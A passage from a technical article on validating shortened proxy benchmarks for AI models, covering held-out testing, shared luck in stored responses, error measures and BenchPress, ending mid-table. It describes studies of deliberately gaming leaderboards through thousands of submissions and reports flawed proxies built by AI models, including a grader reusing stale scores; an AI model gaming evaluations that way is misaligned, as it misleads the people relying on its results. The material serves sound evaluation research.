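This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that most methods fail on stronger models, because they measured errors in scores, not in ranks. In the example of the shrinking formula, new models with true scores of 0.80 and 0.75 would get predictions of 0.625 and 0.60, which are far too low but in the correct order. A leaderboard would rank models incorrectly only if it listed these predictions beside the actual reference scores of older models, because an old model with a score of 0.65 would then rank above both.

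The agent results are also easier to achieve in some respects. Ndzomga's subsets keep 30% to 56% of the tasks, whereas 50 items are a tiny part of a benchmark with thousands. The kept tasks also count towards the full score, so a subset with half of the tasks determines half of the score it is meant to predict. None of the five splits holds out the strongest agents as a group. The split by date adds agents one at a time, so each new agent usually has recent competitors among the source agents.

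Ndzomga warns that a large jump in ability could also make the ranking unreliable. If new agents solve nearly every task that was once of medium difficulty, the subset can no longer separate them. The two studies therefore support much of the same practical advice. A developer with an unusually strong new model should not rely on a score predicted from weaker ones. Ranking models by their plain averages on the same tasks is safer, provided those tasks are still hard enough to separate the models.

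### How many source models are enough?

The number of fully evaluated agents needed depends on how much the builder wants to learn from them. For the medium-difficulty rule, Ndzomga estimates that five to ten give a usable start and about 15 are needed for stable results. The rule needs only a rough success rate for each task, and misjudging a task near the edge of the range does little harm.

Searching for the best combination of tasks requires many more agents than the simple rule does. Ndzomga tried a greedy search, which keeps adding the task that most improves the predicted scores. On Terminal-Bench, with 101 agents, the search had a slightly higher average rho than the simple rule (0.988 against 0.980). On Online Mind2Web, with 22 agents, its average rho was only 0.612, against 0.921 for the simple rule. Mind2Web gave the search 300 tasks to choose from and few agents to test them on,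 so it could easily select tasks that fit those agents' scores by chance.

More source models also help when the method is fixed, though with diminishing returns. Ok and colleagues chose items using the 10, 15 or 20 oldest of their 30 models and obtained rho values of 0.917, 0.936 and 0.938, respectively, on the newer ones. Each value comes from one split with different held-out models, so the small differences mean little. Helm and colleagues also found that prediction errors fell as they added source models. Variety matters too, because ten more versions of a familiar model add little information about an unfamiliar one.

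### Two errors in cross-validation

When few models are available, a builder can use *cross-validation*, which means holding out one model or group at a time, building the proxy on the rest, and combining the results after every model has been held out once. Song and colleagues test PACE this way. The procedure is sound only if each round repeats every decision that used the models' results.

The usual mistake is to choose the items using all the models and cross-validate only the formula. In the worthless-items example, a builder could select the best 20 of 1,000 items using all 15 models, then refit their weights 15 times, leaving out one model each time. The proxy would still look excellent, because the builder had already used the left-out model's results to choose the items. The same problem arises if the builder uses all the models to choose the number of items, the regression settings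 or the method. Ndzomga selects the tasks again in every round. But the "best method" columns in the table above show whichever method did best on each benchmark's held-out results, so the averages are a safer guide to what a new user would get.

Ok and colleagues' figure of 0.925 for random splits has a related limitation. They chose the items without the held-out models, but used all 30 models to form the categories the items came from. Their end-to-end test avoids this by also rebuilding the categories without the held-out models. Before both tests, they removed the items that all 30 models got right, which doesn't affect the ranking of those 30 because such items add the same amount to every score.

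The other error makes a proxy look worse than it is. Suppose a formula has learned nothing and predicts, for each held-out model, the average reference score of the other models. If $S$ is the sum of all $K$ scores, the prediction for model $m$ is

$$\hat{r}_m = \frac{S-r_m}{K-1}.$$

The prediction falls linearly as $r_m$ rises. The best model gets the lowest prediction because leaving it out lowers the average the most, and the worst model gets the highest. For five models with scores of 0.72, 0.64, 0.61, 0.50 and 0.35, the predictions are 0.525, 0.545, 0.553, 0.580 and 0.618. Pearson's coefficient, rho and tau are all exactly -1, although a formula with no information should get about 0.

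An informative formula can show the same effect if it pulls predictions strongly towards the average. With ten models, a formula that orders them perfectly but shrinks every gap to a tenth of its size would give the same prediction for all ten. This happens because each prediction comes from a slightly different formula, so the predictions aren't comparable. Holding out at least two models at a time and comparing only models that were held out together fixes this. A constant prediction then produces a tie, which counts as half correct and gives an accuracy of 0.5. A proxy that takes a plain average over a fixed set of items doesn't have this problem.

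### When developers start using the proxy

In all of these tests, nobody had used the proxy to develop the held-out models. This changes once a team uses the proxy to make decisions. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 0.70, and keeps the one that scores best on a 50-item proxy. By Wang's rule of thumb for comparing models on the same items, the winner will appear almost nine points better than the average version. On 500 items, the illusory gain would be just under three points. The proxy's low price makes this worse by encouraging people to run it more often.

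Ordinary benchmarks provide some reassuring evidence. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study that found little severe overfitting from repeated use of a leaderboard in more than 100 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. One explanation is that developers mostly react to clear improvements on the previous best, so they learn little about the particular test items.

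Allouah and Duchi argue that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several scores, because a model can then be the best in many different ways. In their theoretical analysis, the number of test items needed for reliable results grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions if the number of criteria is fixed, but with the square root if there are enough criteria. They also attacked copies of four language-model leaderboards with programs that send each question to one of two models. They submitted thousands of random versions, looked at the feedback, and combined the versions into a final entry by majority vote.

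When the attacker saw only record-setting overall scores, the final entry came first on the reused items but not on held-out items in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the attacker saw the per-task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on all tasks. The attacks were designed to deceive and used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development causes the same problem. Still, thousands of automated trials are affordable on a proxy that costs a few dollars and reports separate scores by category.

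Developers can also train a model on material that resembles the proxy. If the proxy's questions are unlike the reference's tasks, this can raise the proxy score without improving the model on the reference.

Keeping some items private helps detect tuning to specific items. Wu and colleagues withhold 80 of their 240 tasks for this purpose, but their 40-task version uses only public ones. Private items of the same type can't expose a model that has learned little beyond the proxy's kind of task, and detecting that requires the reference evaluation. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and choosing new tasks if rho falls below 0.75. That threshold is lenient, since a rho of 0.75 means that about 22% of model pairs are in the wrong order if scores are normally distributed. Such a check is most informative on models that the team developed with the proxy, since earlier tests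 did not cover them.

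## Does the agreement hold when the responses are collected again?

A test on held-out models can still make a proxy look too good if both scores come from the same answers. People who shorten a benchmark usually run each model once on all the items, store the responses, and score the subset from the stored responses to its items. A lucky answer on the subset then raises the full score too. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* relies on stored predictions and notes that earlier work did the same. Huang and colleagues compared scores on their 300-question subsets with full scores that included the same 300 answers.

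### How much agreement luck can produce

Suppose all the models are equally able, so there is no true ranking to find. Each mark is then pure luck, with some variance $\sigma^2$, and the marks are independent. Across models, the score on a random subset of $n$ items has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, and the score on all $N$ items has a variance of $\sigma^2/N$. The subset makes up a share $n/N$ of the full score, so their covariance is $(n/N)(\sigma^2/n) = \sigma^2/N$. The correlation is therefore

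$$\frac{\sigma^2/N}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2/n)(\sigma^2/N)}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{N}}.$$

Even if no model is better than any other, models' scores on 100 of a benchmark's 500 items have a correlation of 0.45 with their scores on all 500. If many people each tossed a fair coin 500 times, their number of heads in the first 100 tosses would have the same correlation with their total. With normally distributed scores, this correlation means that the subset and the full benchmark rank about 65% of model pairs in the same order.

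Larger subsets produce more of this agreement. Luck alone gives a correlation of 0.32 when the subset has 50 of 500 items and 0.71 when it has 250. Ndzomga's subsets, which keep 30% to 56% of an agent benchmark's tasks, would have correlations between 0.55 and 0.75 from luck alone. The rank correlations above 0.9 in that study are well above this range, but zero is the wrong baseline for judging them.

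When models really do differ, luck matters less. If the subset is random and the noise is independent across items, running the models again on the subset changes the expected correlation with the stored full score to

$$\rho_{\text{fresh}} = \text{rel}_r \times \rho_{\text{stored}},$$

where $\text{rel}_r$ is the reliability of the reference. Fresh responses still reflect the real differences between models but no longer share the luck in the stored scores. The table assumes a subset of 100 of 500 items and a reference whose noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified.

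| Standard deviation of true scores | Stored subset and full score | Stored subset and the other 400 items | Fresh subset and stored full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 points | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 15 points | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The shortcut does almost no harm for a broad panel of models, but for close competitors it inflates the correlation from 0.60 to 0.75 and the expected pairwise accuracy from about 0.70 to 0.77.

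### The correction that psychologists use

Psychologists faced this problem when they shortened intelligence tests and questionnaires. A short form is usually a selection of the full test's questions or subtests, and researchers often validate it by rescoring answers already collected with the full test. Smith, McCarthy and Anderson (2000), in *On the sins of short-form development*, criticised this literature for assuming too readily that the full test's validity carries over to the short form. They argued for holding short forms to high standards, not for abandoning them.

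P. Levy published a formula in 1967 for removing the shared error from such a correlation. Aubry and Bourdin (2018), in *Short Forms of Wechsler Scales Assessing the Intellectually Gifted Children*, used a modified version to evaluate forms that keep two or four of an intelligence test's ten core subtests. The principle is to subtract the part of the correlation that comes from the short form's own error. For benchmark scores, this gives

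$$\rho' = \rho_{\text{stored}} - (1-\text{rel}_p)\,\frac{n\,\sigma_p}{N\,\sigma_r},$$

where $\text{rel}_p$ is the reliability of the subset, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of the models' subset scores and full scores. In the middle row of the table, the subset has a reliability of 0.44, and the standard deviations are 4.5 and 3.35 points. The correction subtracts 0.56 × 0.27, or 0.15, which lowers 0.75 to the 0.60 that fresh responses would give. If the models are equally able, the reliability is 0 and the correction removes the whole correlation.

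This step has to come before any correction for attenuation, because that correction assumes independent errors. In the same example, correcting the stored correlation for attenuation without this step gives 1.25, which is impossible for a correlation. Doing this step first gives 1, which is right because the subset and the full benchmark measure the same ability in the example.

Like the correction for attenuation, this correction needs a good estimate of reliability. A simpler check is to correlate the short form with the items it leaves out. Fung, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric evaluation of the problematic internet use questionnaire in Chinese emerging adults*, tested nine-item and six-item forms of an 18-item questionnaire. Both correlated very strongly with the full questionnaire, but their correlations with the remaining items were only 0.70 and 0.60. Even if the 18 items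 were uncorrelated, the two forms would have correlated at 0.71 and 0.58 with the total, because the total includes their items.

Giving people both forms on separate occasions is a more direct solution. *A New Approach of Personality and Psychiatric Disorders*, which shortens a personality questionnaire, recommends this because correlations from a single sitting may be too high. In *A new method for estimating the variance overlap*, Pfeiffer, Hagemann and Backenstrass (2011) randomly assigned people to four groups that took different combinations of the long and short forms, so they could estimate and remove the effects that weaken the correlation between the forms.

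Separate testing can also show whether people answer the same questions differently in a shorter test. Plumridge (1994), in *Two- and Four-Subtest Short Forms of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale-Revised*, gave 20 students a two-subtest form and then the rest of the intelligence test. The short form estimated an average IQ of 101.3, close to the full test's 100.6. For another 20 students, who took the standard test, she calculated the short-form score from the same two subtests and got an average of 112.6, against 106.7 for the full test. The direction of any effect from giving the short form first is uncertain, because an earlier study had found a larger overestimate when the short form came first, and Plumridge's four-subtest forms worked about equally well either way.

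AI models are easier to retest than people because they don't get tired and, if each item starts in a new session, they have no access to their earlier answers. The main obstacle is the cost of running them again.

### Four ways to separate the scores

In *Test Reliability and Effective Test Length*, Angoff distinguished three ways of relating a short test to a full one: giving the short test separately, scoring it as part of the full test, and correlating it with the rest of the full test. A benchmark builder has similar options, and the right one depends on whether the builder wants to remove prediction noise, data noise or both.

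Running the models again on the same items does not remove data noise. Suppose that equally able models always give the same answer to the same item, but each knows the answers to a different random selection of the 500 items. The correlation between scores on 100 of the items and scores on the full set is again 0.45. A new run would give exactly the same scores, so the correlation would stay at 0.45. It would fall to zero if the scores on the 100 items were compared with scores on 500 new items from the same source.

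| Comparison | Removes shared prediction noise | Removes shared data noise | New runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset with the remaining 400 items | Yes | Yes | None |
| Fresh responses to the subset with the stored full score | Yes | No | 100 items |
| Fresh responses to the subset with a new run of the full reference | Yes | No | 600 items |
| Subset with 500 new items from the same source | Yes | Yes | 500 items |

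Comparing the subset with the remaining items is free, but it has a serious weakness if the builder used the same models to choose the subset. For any model, the difference between its score on the remaining items and its score on the subset is

$$\frac{N}{N-n}\,(r_m - \hat{r}_m).$$

A search that makes each subset score match the full score also makes it match the score on the remaining items. With the chart alone on a page, Huang and colleagues' subset differed from the full set by an average of 0.06 points, and so from the other 1,140 questions by an average of 0.07 points. For their eight pilot models, that comparison would look nearly perfect however much the answers changed on a second run. If one answer in ten switched between right and wrong from one run to the next, a new run on the 300 questions would typically differ from the stored full score by about a point.

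Running only the subset again tests whether a new run of the cheap benchmark would reproduce the reference's result, which is what most users of a proxy want to know. Running both the subset and the reference again costs much more, but it helps when the stored results are old. If a provider has changed a model since then, that change may make the new proxy score disagree with the old reference score. Running both at about the same time avoids this problem, and comparing the old and new reference runs also gives an estimate of the reference's reliability.

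New items test whether the proxy predicts ability beyond the original items. Writing them can be expensive, but a builder can approximate this test by setting aside some of the original items before choosing the subset, as *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* does.

Splitting the same responses repeatedly doesn't replace a new run. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026), a reanalysis of the agent benchmark SkillsBench, averages some of its results over 2,000 random splits of stored trials. It warns that these splits reuse the same trials and provide no new replications. More splits make the average less dependent on how the trials happened to be divided, but they can't show what the agents would do if they were run again.

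### When reuse is legitimate

Reusing responses is correct when the stored score is the target. Suppose an agent's run on 500 items stopped after 400 because of a server failure, and the evaluator wants to estimate what the complete run would have scored. Luck on the first 400 items is part of that score, so it belongs in the estimate. The same is true when a leaderboard's maintainers want to store a few items that reproduce its published ranking. A builder who wants to know which model is better has a different target, because the models' abilities don't depend on luck in the stored run.

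*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* studies the first kind of target, using an analytics agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of monthly users. The developers frequently test new versions of the agent on 519 questions, and a full run takes about three hours. The study covers 574 runs from 52 days. It uses the 287 runs from the first 28 days for calibration and tests its methods on the other 287. For every test run, the partial score uses some of the same pass-or-fail verdicts as the full score.

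One method also reuses verdicts from earlier runs. If the agent nearly always passed or nearly always failed a question over the past seven days, the method fills in the more common verdict instead of asking the question again. A threshold sets how consistent the past verdicts must be, and a looser threshold skips more questions. The table compares this method with a random sample and with a fixed subset that covers the range of difficulty. The study adjusts the fixed subset's scores with item response theory.

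| Method | Questions run | Mean error (points) | Rho | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past verdicts | 20.3% | 7.36 | 0.905 | 0.733 |
| Random sample | 19.3% | 2.94 | 0.911 | 0.751 |
| Fixed subset | 19.3% | 2.65 | 0.930 | 0.770 |
| Past verdicts | 38.7% | 4.62 | 0.963 | 0.846 |
| Random sample | 38.5% | 1.79 | 0.957 | 0.829 |
| Fixed subset | 38.5% | 1.40 | 0.972 | 0.859 |
| Past verdicts | 79.0% | 0.91 | 0.996 | 0.967 |
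| Random sample | 77.1% | 0.69 | 0.989 | 0.923 |
| Fixed subset | 77.1% | 0.47 | 0.994 | 0.941 |

With about a fifth of the questions, past verdicts gave scores with two and a half times the error of a random sample but ranked the runs almost as well. With more questions, they ranked the runs better than the random sample did, but their scores were still less accurate.

This is probably because filling in the more common verdict shifts every run's score by a similar amount. Suppose the method records 300 questions with a 90% pass rate as all passes, and 100 questions with a 10% pass rate as all failures. On average, this adds 30 incorrect passes and removes 10 correct ones. The score is then 20/519, or 3.9 points, too high, but the order of runs that use the same past verdicts hardly changes.

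The method can miss a new failure for the same reason. If an update breaks 40 questions that the agent used to pass every time, the true score falls by 7.7 points, but the estimated score doesn't change if the method fills in all 40 from past runs. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* warns that developers need to watch for outdated verdicts and acknowledges that average errors and rank correlations don't directly measure how often a method misses a regression.

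Shared luck also affects the rank correlations in this study, and it affects them more for past verdicts than for random samples. The past-verdicts method runs the questions with the least predictable outcomes, which contribute the most noise to the full score. Suppose it runs 105 questions that the agent passes half the time and fills in 414 that the agent passes either 90% or 10% of the time. The 105 questions account for 41% of the noise variance, so luck alone would produce a correlation of 0.64. With a random sample of 105 questions, luck alone would produce a correlation of 0.45.

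But luck probably explains little of the overall agreement. The errors and correlations for random samples imply that the runs' full scores have a standard deviation of roughly seven points. If prediction noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the reliability of a full run is about 0.95. Fresh responses would then lower the correlation between scores on a random sample of 100 questions and full scores from 0.91 to about 0.87. The correlation would fall further among versions with similar scores.

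The most accurate method was *adaptive testing*, which chooses each question based on the agent's previous answers. Its best version had an average error of 1.03 points with 200 questions. The developers still adopted the fixed subsets because they are simpler to run and allow direct comparisons on the same questions. They applied these subsets without recalibration to 299 runs of five other families of agents. The average error with 200 questions was 1.47 points, close to the 1.40 for the original agent.

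A fixed subset may still become less accurate as the agent changes. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* recommends recalibrating it after a material change to the model, prompts or tools, or after a lasting shift in the results on individual questions. It also recommends running the full benchmark periodically to measure the subset's current error.

### What else changes in a new collection

A second collection should differ from the first only by chance, but the software and settings often change too. Evaluators may use a different temperature, time limit or set of tools, and saving computing power can introduce further changes. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends separate checks for using fewer items, grouping requests into batches, and storing a model's numbers at lower precision, because each can fail in a different way. Judges' scores and subgroup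 results can also change when overall accuracy doesn't.

Incomplete answers are a common problem, and a limit on output length affects models that write long answers the most. If the limit cuts off 8% of a model's answers, and 70% of those would have been correct, the model loses 5.6 points for a reason unrelated to its ability. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 built a proxy for SWE-bench Verified using stored answers that included visibly incomplete ones from Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of which stopped in the middle of a conditional statement. When the researchers collected complete answers, Flash's average score rose, closing much of the apparent gap with the other models.

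That proxy's collection scripts had two other faults. They joined a model's reasoning to its final answer, and when they resent a question, they kept the new answer only if it was at least as long as the old one. Selecting answers by length can change a score, especially when the grade depends on length, as it did here. Selecting by correctness is worse. If a script retries every wrong answer once and keeps any success, a model that solves 60% of items on each independent attempt will score 84%, and one that solves 70% will score 91%. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, and retrying only some models could reverse their order.

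Rules for missing results can have a similar effect. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* compares two collections of SkillsBench results, one that excluded trials that timed out and one that included them. It therefore cautions against attributing differences between the collections solely to the passage of time or to model changes. Excluding timed-out trials can favour slow agents, because their failures are left out of the average.

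Providers can update a model without changing its name, and a service may send requests to a different model from the one requested. In the GPT-5.4 experiment, requests for Kimi K2.5, a source model, went to Kimi K2.6, so the proxy was tuned on answers from a model that was supposed to be held out for testing it.

The grader can change too, especially if it uses an AI judge. It can also wrongly reuse old grades. Claude Opus 4.7 built a proxy whose grader stored the judge's decisions by task and model name, without checking whether the answer had changed. A new answer could therefore get an old answer's grade, so collecting new responses alone can't fix a grader like this. The judge sometimes lowered the score of an answer that had passed the programmed tests, but held-out models had no stored decisions and avoided this penalty.

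### A protocol for fresh responses

Zhu and colleagues collect fresh responses from all source and held-out models after the builder submits the proxy. They keep the prompts and grader fixed, accept only complete final answers, and retry failed or incomplete requests without considering the score or length of the answer. This matters for more than bookkeeping: one proxy's accuracy on source-model pairs fell from 0.90 on stored answers to 0.55 on fresh ones. A builder can adapt their procedure as follows:

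1. Save a numbered version of the proxy with its exact items, prompts, grading code and any reference answers. If the grader uses an AI judge, record the judge's version, prompt and settings.
2. List the models and their exact versions where the provider makes these available. Fix the temperature, tools, time limit, output limit and number of runs. Choose the measure of agreement and the rule for ties at the same time.
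3. Decide which technical failures justify another attempt and how many attempts to allow. Apply the same rule to every model, and never use an answer's correctness or length to decide whether to keep it. Decide in advance how to score items that still have no complete answer.
4. Clear stored answers and grades. If the grader needs to save its decisions, link each one to the exact text of the answer.
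5. Collect the responses. If the budget allows a new reference run, do it during the same period and alternate between models, so that a temporary server problem doesn't affect only one of them.
6. Grade every response with the saved grader and report all the results, including the number of retries and missing answers for each model.

A time limit can be part of the task, so running out of time should count as a failure if the reference evaluation treats it that way. A server outage, however, is not evidence about the model's ability. The retry rule should distinguish between the two and be set before anyone sees the results.

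If agreement falls, regrading the old answers with the saved grader shows whether the grading has changed. If the old grades stay the same, the cause is in the new answers, which may differ because of chance, a different output limit or a different model version. Zhu and colleagues allowed longer outputs in their new collection, so they caution that the changes in GPT-5.4's results reflect both the new procedure and normal variation.

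If a random subset has a correlation of 0.75 on the stored answers and the reference has a reliability of 0.80, the correlation will normally drop to about 0.60 when the responses are collected again. A drop to 0.20 would suggest that the collection conditions had changed or that the builder had fitted the subset to the stored answers, provided there were enough models to rule out chance. If the builder then revises the proxy to improve its agreement on the new answers, the next test needs another collection, because those answers were used to build the proxy.

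## Do the proxy's scores match the reference's scores?

A proxy can rank held-out models correctly on fresh responses and still give every model the wrong score, as the compressed and shifted proxies in the opening section do. Three measures show the size and form of these errors.

### Error, bias and spread

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between a model's two scores. *Signed bias* is the average difference with its sign kept, so it is positive if the proxy scores models too high overall:

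$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_m |\hat{r}_m - r_m|, \qquad \text{Bias} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_m (\hat{r}_m - r_m).$$

The *spread ratio* is $\sigma_p/\sigma_r$, the standard deviation of the models' proxy scores divided by that of their reference scores. Below 1, the proxy compresses the differences between models, and above 1 it exaggerates them. (A wide spread can also be noise, so the ratio doesn't show whether the proxy can tell two models apart.)

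The table returns to the five models used earlier to explain tau.

| Model | Reference | Proxy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.80 | +0.08 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.70 | +0.06 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.74 | +0.13 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| E | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.20 |

The mean absolute error is 0.118 and the bias is +0.118. They are equal because every model scores higher on the proxy than on the reference. If half of the models scored 0.10 higher on the proxy and the rest scored 0.10 lower, the error would be 0.10 and the bias would be zero. The standard deviation is 0.088 for the proxy's scores and 0.128 for the reference's, which gives a spread ratio of 0.69.

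### What the error consists of

The mean squared error splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{MSE} = (\mu_p-\mu_r)^2 + (\sigma_p-\sigma_r)^2 + 2\sigma_p\sigma_r(1-\rho_P),$$

where $\mu_p$ and $\mu_r$ are the average scores and $\rho_P$ is Pearson's coefficient. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026), a paper on neural networks that predict numbers, gives a short proof. Each error is the gap between the two averages plus the difference between the model's distances from them. When one squares and averages the errors, the cross terms vanish, because distances from an average add up to zero.

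| Part | Value in the example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.0139 | Subtracting a constant |
| Squared difference of standard deviations | 0.0016 | Stretching or shrinking the scores |
| Imperfect correlation | 0.0007 | No linear rescaling |

The total mean squared error is 0.0163, and the constant shift accounts for about 86% of it, so a linear rescaling can remove most of the error. The best-fitting line turns a proxy score $\hat{r}$ into $1.406\,\hat{r} - 0.395$, and the five scores become 0.73, 0.59, 0.65, 0.48 and 0.38. The mean absolute error drops from 0.118 to 0.030, and the mean squared error to 0.0011. This is more than the 0.0007 in the table because stretching the scores also increases their scatter.

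Rescaling the proxy's scores does not improve the ranking, because it adds no information about which model is better. A line with a positive slope keeps the models in the same order, so tau is still 0.8 and the proxy still wrongly ranks C above B. The gap between them grows from 4 points to 5.6.

A builder also needs reference scores to fit the line, so they have to test the rescaled proxy on held-out models, as with any other fitted formula. A line fitted without model E predicts 0.43 for it, which is 8 points too high, compared with only 3 points too high when E is included in the fit.

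### The constant prediction as a baseline

Predicting 0.564, the average reference score, for all five models gives a mean absolute error of 0.111. This is slightly better than the proxy's 0.118, although a constant prediction cannot rank the models. The comparison favours the constant because it is calculated from the same five scores it predicts. Predicting each model's score as the average of the other four gives an error of 0.139. An error of 0.118 therefore shows little about the quality of this proxy, which puts nine of ten pairs of models in the right order.

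Predicting the average reference score for every model has a small error when the models' scores are similar. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 5 points gives an error of about 4 points. Song and colleagues report an error below 4 points for PACE, but how good that is depends on how widely the 14 models' scores vary. PACE's pairwise accuracy of about 85% is better evidence that its formula does more than predict the average.

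Of Zhu and colleagues' ten proxies, the one that DeepSeek-V4-Flash built for SWE-bench Verified had the smallest error, at 0.030, but its pairwise accuracy was 0.43, a little worse than guessing. The proxy that Claude Opus 4.7 built for the same reference scored every model too high, by 0.222 on average, yet it had the highest rank correlation of the five proxies for that reference.

Any report of a proxy's error should therefore include the error of predicting a constant, taken from the source models, for the same held-out models. Dividing the proxy's error by the constant's makes results on different references easier to compare. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) make a similar adjustment when they average errors over several datasets. They weight each dataset in inverse proportion to the standard deviation of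 its models' scores, so that a dataset doesn't look easy to predict just because its models have similar scores.

### Why regression pulls scores together

A proxy that uses a regression formula will usually have a spread ratio below 1, because regression pulls noisy scores towards the source models' average, as in the earlier example with a stronger held-out model. For a least-squares line, the standard deviation of the predictions on the models used to fit it is $\rho_P\sigma_r$, so the spread ratio on those models equals the correlation.

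Suppose the models' true scores have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the predictions correlate with them at 0.8. On average, the predicted distance from the mean is $0.8^2$, or 64%, of the true distance. A model with a true score of 0.80 gets an average prediction of 0.73, and one with a true score of 0.40 gets 0.47. The formula underrates strong models and overrates weak ones. Bowyer and colleagues saw the same pattern in their predictions.

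The same formula is also right on average among models that get the same prediction. For example, the models for which it predicts 0.73 have true scores that average 0.73. Some of these are ordinary models that happened to do well on the proxy, and their lower true scores offset the higher ones of the strong models. Stretching the predictions to match the reference's full spread would remove the compression but raise the mean squared error from 0.0036 to 0.0040.

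Compression matters most for threshold decisions. Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that scores at least 0.75 on the reference. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 models from the distribution above, assuming scores are normally distributed. About 67 of them reach the threshold on the reference.

| Rule | Models flagged | Correctly flagged | Missed | Decisions that are right |
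|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that no model reaches 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 93% |
| Flag predictions of at least 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 46 | 94% |
| Stretch the predictions to full spread, then flag | 67 | 35 | 32 | 94% |

The regression misses more than two thirds of the models that need safeguards, even though a very high share of its decisions are right. That share is almost useless here, because a rule that never flags any model is right 93% of the time. An evaluator should report missed models and false alarms separately. For a low minimum standard, such as 0.45, the regression makes the opposite error and passes 46 of the 67 models that should fail.

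Stretching the scores catches more models but also produces more false alarms. A more direct remedy is to choose a proxy cut-off that suits the decision instead of copying the reference's threshold. To catch 90% of the models above 0.75, the developer would have to flag every prediction above roughly 0.66, or about 240 of the 1,000 models. Running the reference on those 240 would then identify the 60 or so that need safeguards, and the other 760 would not need the reference evaluation.

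### Better checks than a correlation coefficient

In the five-model example, Pearson's coefficient is 0.97, although the proxy's scores are wrong by 6 to 20 points. The coefficient doesn't change when every proxy score is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare two instruments that measure, for example, blood pressure. The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman popularised a plot for this in the 1980s. For benchmarks, each point is a model, with the average of its two scores on the horizontal axis and the difference between them on the vertical axis. One horizontal line marks the mean difference, and two more mark the *limits of agreement*, which are 1.96 standard deviations of the differences above and below that mean. If the differences are normally distributed, about 95% of them should fall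 between the limits.

For the five models, the mean difference is 0.118 and the limits are 0.01 and 0.22. So the proxy will typically overrate a model by 1 to 22 points, though the limits are very uncertain with only five models. On the plot, the difference falls from 0.20 for the weakest model to 0.08 for the strongest, which shows the compression.

The horizontal axis shows the average of the two scores because differences plotted against the reference alone would slope downward even if the two benchmarks were equally noisy and had the same spread. This happens because a model with a lucky reference score tends to do worse on the proxy. Plotted against the average, the differences slope only if one benchmark has a wider spread than the other, so a regression-based proxy will nearly always show a slope.

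Lawrence Lin's *concordance coefficient*, from 1989, condenses the comparison into one number:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\rho_P\sigma_p\sigma_r}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_r^2+(\mu_p-\mu_r)^2}.$$

The concordance correlation coefficient equals 1 only if every proxy score matches its reference score. It is lower if the proxy's scores are shifted from the reference's or have a different spread, and it is 0 for a constant prediction. The five-model proxy has a concordance of 0.57 and a Pearson correlation of 0.97. Rescaling its scores raises the concordance to 0.97.

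Like correlation, concordance rises when the models cover a wider range of ability, and it does not test the order of close competitors. The close proxy in the opening section has a concordance of 0.98 even though it ranked the wrong model first. Concordance is therefore useful alongside pairwise accuracy but cannot replace it.

### BenchPress

The most thorough attempt to predict scores across many benchmarks is BenchPress, which Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research present in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Developers report different benchmarks for different models, so only 2,604 cells of the table, or 23.3%, contain a score. BenchPress fills in the rest in four steps:

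1. Convert each percentage score $s$ to $\log(s/(100-s))$. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, so that a rise from 90 to 99 counts for slightly more than a rise from 50 to 90.
2. Give every benchmark the same mean and standard deviation.
3. Fit a formula to the known cells and use it to predict the empty ones.
4. Convert the predictions back to the original scale.

The formula for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

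$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_b - \bar{x}) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

It starts from the overall average $\bar{x}$ and adjusts for how strong the model is and how high scores on the benchmark tend to be. The last two terms allow for models that are better at some kinds of benchmark than others. Each model has two hidden numbers, $u$, and each benchmark has two matching ones, $v$. The fitting procedure alternates between solving for $u$ with $v$ fixed and solving for $v$ with $u$ fixed, with a penalty on large values.

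Two numbers per model are enough because scores on different benchmarks are correlated. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos extracted the main patterns from the completed table, the strongest followed general capability, and the next separated long-context and coding benchmarks from competition mathematics and web search. Two patterns explained over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no gaps. But those parts ranged from 42 models on four benchmarks to six models on 13, and two patterns can explain much of the variation in tables that small by chance. Their test on hidden scores is better evidence, because two patterns gave smaller errors than fewer or more.

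In repeated tests that hid about half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.63 points, compared with 10.04 for predicting each benchmark's average. GPT-5.5, given the results of five similar models, had a median error of 4.70 points when the prompt hid all the names and 3.50 when the names were visible. The lower error may be partly because it had memorized published results. The median doesn't show how large the worst errors are. Half of BenchPress's errors are larger than 4.63 points, and some are much larger.

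Results on two other tables show why the baseline matters.

| Table of scores | BenchPress, median error | Constant for each benchmark, median error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
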